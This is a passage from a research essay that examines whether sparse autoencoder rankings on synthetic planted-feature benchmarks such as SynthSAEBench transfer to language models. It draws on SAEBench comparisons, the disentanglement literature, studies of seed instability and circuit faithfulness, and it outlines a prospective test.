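Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several results from language models that also appear on SynthSAEBench, and conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers. Most of the language-model results come from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

| Comparison | SynthSAEBench | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | best latents, below-average reconstruction | best on 5 of 8 metrics on Gemma-2-2B at typical L0, worse reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK |
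| Matching Pursuit | best reconstruction, worst F1 | good reconstruction, poor SAEBench scores |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | nearly equal at an L0 of 20–25 | similar at low L0, JumpReLU better at high L0 |
| L1 | low F1 and the lowest explained variance | worst reconstruction, behind the others on most metrics |
| SAEs and supervised probes | probes better | probes better |

The evidence on Matching Pursuit is the most limited. SAEBench did not include it, and its entry in the table relies on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary of an earlier test by Chanin.

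The result for Matryoshka SAEs is more substantial, but it varies between language models. They led on SCR, the test of removing a spurious correlation, on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model, which they suggest represents the concepts in the test, such as professions, less well. SynthSAEBench has the same number of dimensions as Pythia-160M and activations of similar length, but its ranking of Matryoshka SAEs agrees better with Gemma-2-2B. Because the two language models rank them differently, a ranking from planted data cannot carry over to both.

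The rankings for reconstruction are also similar. On SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 25, JumpReLU came first among the four designs that both studies tested with ordinary encoders, followed by BatchTopK, Matryoshka and L1. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU and the rest of the order was the same. But agreement this close would occur by chance one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four designs would match at least this well.

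Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than logistic-regression probes on language models, as they did on the benchmark. A method trained on labels should usually beat one trained without them, so this agreement is weak evidence that the benchmark is realistic. The SAE that Claude improved has also since matched the probes on planted data, and no comparable result exists for language models.

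Other data with planted features would have given a misleading ranking. In Korznikov and colleagues' equal-rate test, TopK scored far higher than BatchTopK. SAEBench shows no such gap on Gemma-2-2B, where BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK at low L0 and only Matryoshka is qualitatively different. TopK may have learned far more true features on Gemma without the metrics detecting it, since several of those metrics are unreliable.

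The people who built SynthSAEBench already knew the results it reproduces. Chanin is an author of both benchmarks, and the developer's post says the team deliberately included known difficulties such as hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs had already reduced absorption, a problem that hierarchy causes, so their lead on hierarchical data was unsurprising. The agreement shows that planted data can reproduce known results, which is easier than predicting new ones. However, the main pattern did not depend on one finely tuned setting of the planted data.

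### p-annealing after the board games

The p-annealing result comes closer to a prediction, because Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on chess and Othello before SAEBench existed. It clearly improved on L1 training in those games, but the comparison with Gated SAEs was less clear.

Both findings held on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained with p-annealing did better than L1 SAEs on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. They also had consistently less absorption than Gated SAEs, but Gated SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs preserved predictions about equally well, and only the p-annealing and L1 SAEs did worse.

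The success against L1 only modestly supports the board games as a test, since every other design in SAEBench also beat L1 on those four metrics. Later studies have mostly left out p-annealing. SynthSAEBench, Chanin's audit of SAE metrics and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* each compared four or five designs, none of them p-annealing. They did include BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, which the original board-game comparison did not. The board games may have ranked the designs they tested reasonably well, but that ranking could not predict the better designs that came soon after.

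### A precedent from image models

Machine learning researchers faced a similar problem with disentangled representations, in which each number tracks one factor behind an image, such as an object's position or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models without labels, using six training methods, each with six settings and 50 random seeds. They graded the models on seven image datasets with known factors.

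They also proved that no method can find the right factors from the data alone without further assumptions. The simplest example has two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ with standard normal distributions. Define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Then $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. Any process that generates images from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be rewritten to generate the same images from $u_1$ and $u_2$, but changing either $u$ changes both $z$'s. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images which pair is the true one. Locatello and colleagues extend this to any set of independent factors whose joint distribution has a density.

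The theorem does not directly cover SAEs, because a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have a density. Sparsity can also distinguish the two descriptions. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each active on 10% of inputs, independently, an average of 0.2 factors are active per input. Apart from exact cancellations, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both active whenever either factor is, so an average of 0.38 of them are active per input. Training an SAE for sparsity would therefore favor the description that uses $z_1$ and $z_2$. This helps only if the true features are the sparse ones, which is guaranteed for most planted data but unproven for language models.

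Locatello and colleagues then measured how well settings carried over. They picked the setting with the best score on one dataset, then compared it with a randomly chosen model on a new random seed. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well:

| | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| New metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Researchers who choose an SAE on planted data and then use it on a language model change both the dataset and the metric. In this study, changing both left almost no advantage over random choice, which would score about 50%. Settings did transfer well between two nearly identical datasets, one with plain shapes and the other with the same shapes in random colours. The benefit therefore depended on how similar the datasets were, and nobody can measure that similarity when one of them has unknown features.

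The image study may be too pessimistic a precedent for SAEs. In that study, the training method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Adding the choice of setting raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. On SynthSAEBench, repeated runs of one SAE design give almost the same F1, while F1 varies widely between designs. This makes it easier to identify a good design on planted data, but it does not make the planted data more like a language model.

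*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up, reports that a representation can count as disentangled under one metric but not another. Metrics for SAEs on language models have the same problem, so a ranking from models with known features may fail to carry over to language models simply because quality is measured differently there.

### Features that are not single directions

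In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that a language model may represent some concepts as curves, surfaces, or regions with flat sides. They hope to add such features but expect grading to be difficult. Scores such as MCC compare a latent with one correct direction, which a curved feature does not have.

Suppose a feature takes values spread evenly around a circle. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle, with at most two of them active at once. Rotating all three by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries. After a 60-degree rotation, no latent in the new dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the old one.

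Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose suggest in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that nonlinear features could explain why SAEs depend on their random seed. Different runs might use different straight lines to approximate the same nonlinear feature. If so, tests on planted data made only of single directions would underestimate how much SAEs vary between runs on language models.

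### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and matched the latents one-to-one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

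Low overlap does not prove that the latents are wrong. If a model had 440,000 features and each SAE correctly learned a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30%. But wider SAEs would then share more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they shared less. SAEs learning different subsets of real features could still explain the low overlap if narrow SAEs all learn the same common features and wider ones add different rare ones. The evidence is mixed. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared, but many frequently firing latents were also unique to one SAE.

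SAE designs also rank differently by stability than they do on planted data. On GPT-2, L1 and Gated SAEs shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs did. But L1 was among the worst designs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK was by far the best on Korznikov and colleagues' data.

Dictionaries with similar scores can have very different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with versions trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close to their final values at 5 million tokens. A ranking based on those two scores could therefore carry over perfectly even if the latents were unreliable.

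The instability may matter less for groups of latents. The same work cites a study by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that recurred between runs. The SAEs may have found the same subspaces but divided them up differently, as in the circle example. If so, researchers could trust a claim about a subspace more than a claim about any single latent in it.

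### A test on known and ordinary mechanisms

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues examined faithfulness, a common score for a proposed circuit, by running the same evaluation on networks with known mechanisms and on ordinary language models. To compute faithfulness, researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the network's output matches the original.

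Geng and colleagues swapped some components of reference circuits for others and compared circuits of equal size. The references came from ten InterpBench networks, trained to carry out known algorithms, and from four tasks in ordinary language models, including indirect object identification. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one that reproduced fewer of the intact model's answers on new prompts had the better faithfulness score.

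| Replacement signals | Wrong preference, known mechanisms | Wrong preference, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 0.7–16.3% of pairs | 4.4–7.8% of pairs |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% of pairs | 18.6–53.4% of pairs |

The flaw appeared in both settings, and replacement with zeros made it worse in most tasks. But its rate in one setting did not usefully predict its rate in the other, since the rate varied more than twentyfold among the InterpBench networks alone. On one network, faithfulness always scored the known circuit above an altered one, yet it misranked up to 18.2% of pairs of altered circuits. An SAE metric could likewise give a perfect dictionary the top score and still misrank two imperfect ones.

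These results are about circuits rather than learned features, and the circuits were judged by their behaviour, not their similarity to the known mechanism. But the results support the view that a failure with an identifiable cause is likely to recur elsewhere. Geng and colleagues argue that replacing the outside signals puts the circuit in unnatural conditions. When they restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong preferences reversed.

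### What a prospective test would involve

The comparisons between SynthSAEBench and SAEBench relied on language-model results that were already known. A stronger test would fix the predictions first:

1. Choose about ten SAE designs or training changes that nobody has yet compared on language models.
2. Grade them on several kinds of known features, including planted data with different amounts of crowding and hierarchy, and publish the predicted rankings.
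3. Train every design on at least two language models with several random seeds, using metrics and baselines chosen in advance.
4. Compare the new rankings with the published ones.

The number of designs matters because short rankings often agree by chance. With five designs, the agreement would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings matched exactly or differed by a single swap of neighbouring designs. With ten, a rank correlation of about 0.56 would be enough.

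Repeated training runs are also essential. In Chanin's comparison of similar Matryoshka SAEs, the best SAE according to several common metrics changed with each training seed. RAVEL and sparse probing with the larger set of datasets were more reliable, so they would be sensible choices. The full test would cost more than $1,000 per design and at least $10,000 in total.

Using several planted datasets would make a failed prediction more informative. If the datasets produced different rankings, researchers could use the language-model results to judge which dataset was more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly propose building synthetic datasets based on rival theories of how models represent features, then checking which dataset best reproduces the way SAEs train on language models.

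One candidate for such a test is a method from a reader of the post about Claude's improvements. For each active latent, the method estimates whether removing it would harm the reconstruction, and switches it off if not. This removes about a third of the active latents and gives an F1 of 0.989 on SynthSAEBench, higher than the supervised probes' score. The reader had not tried it on a language model. Because the method works on trained SAEs, researchers could register a prediction and test it without training new ones.
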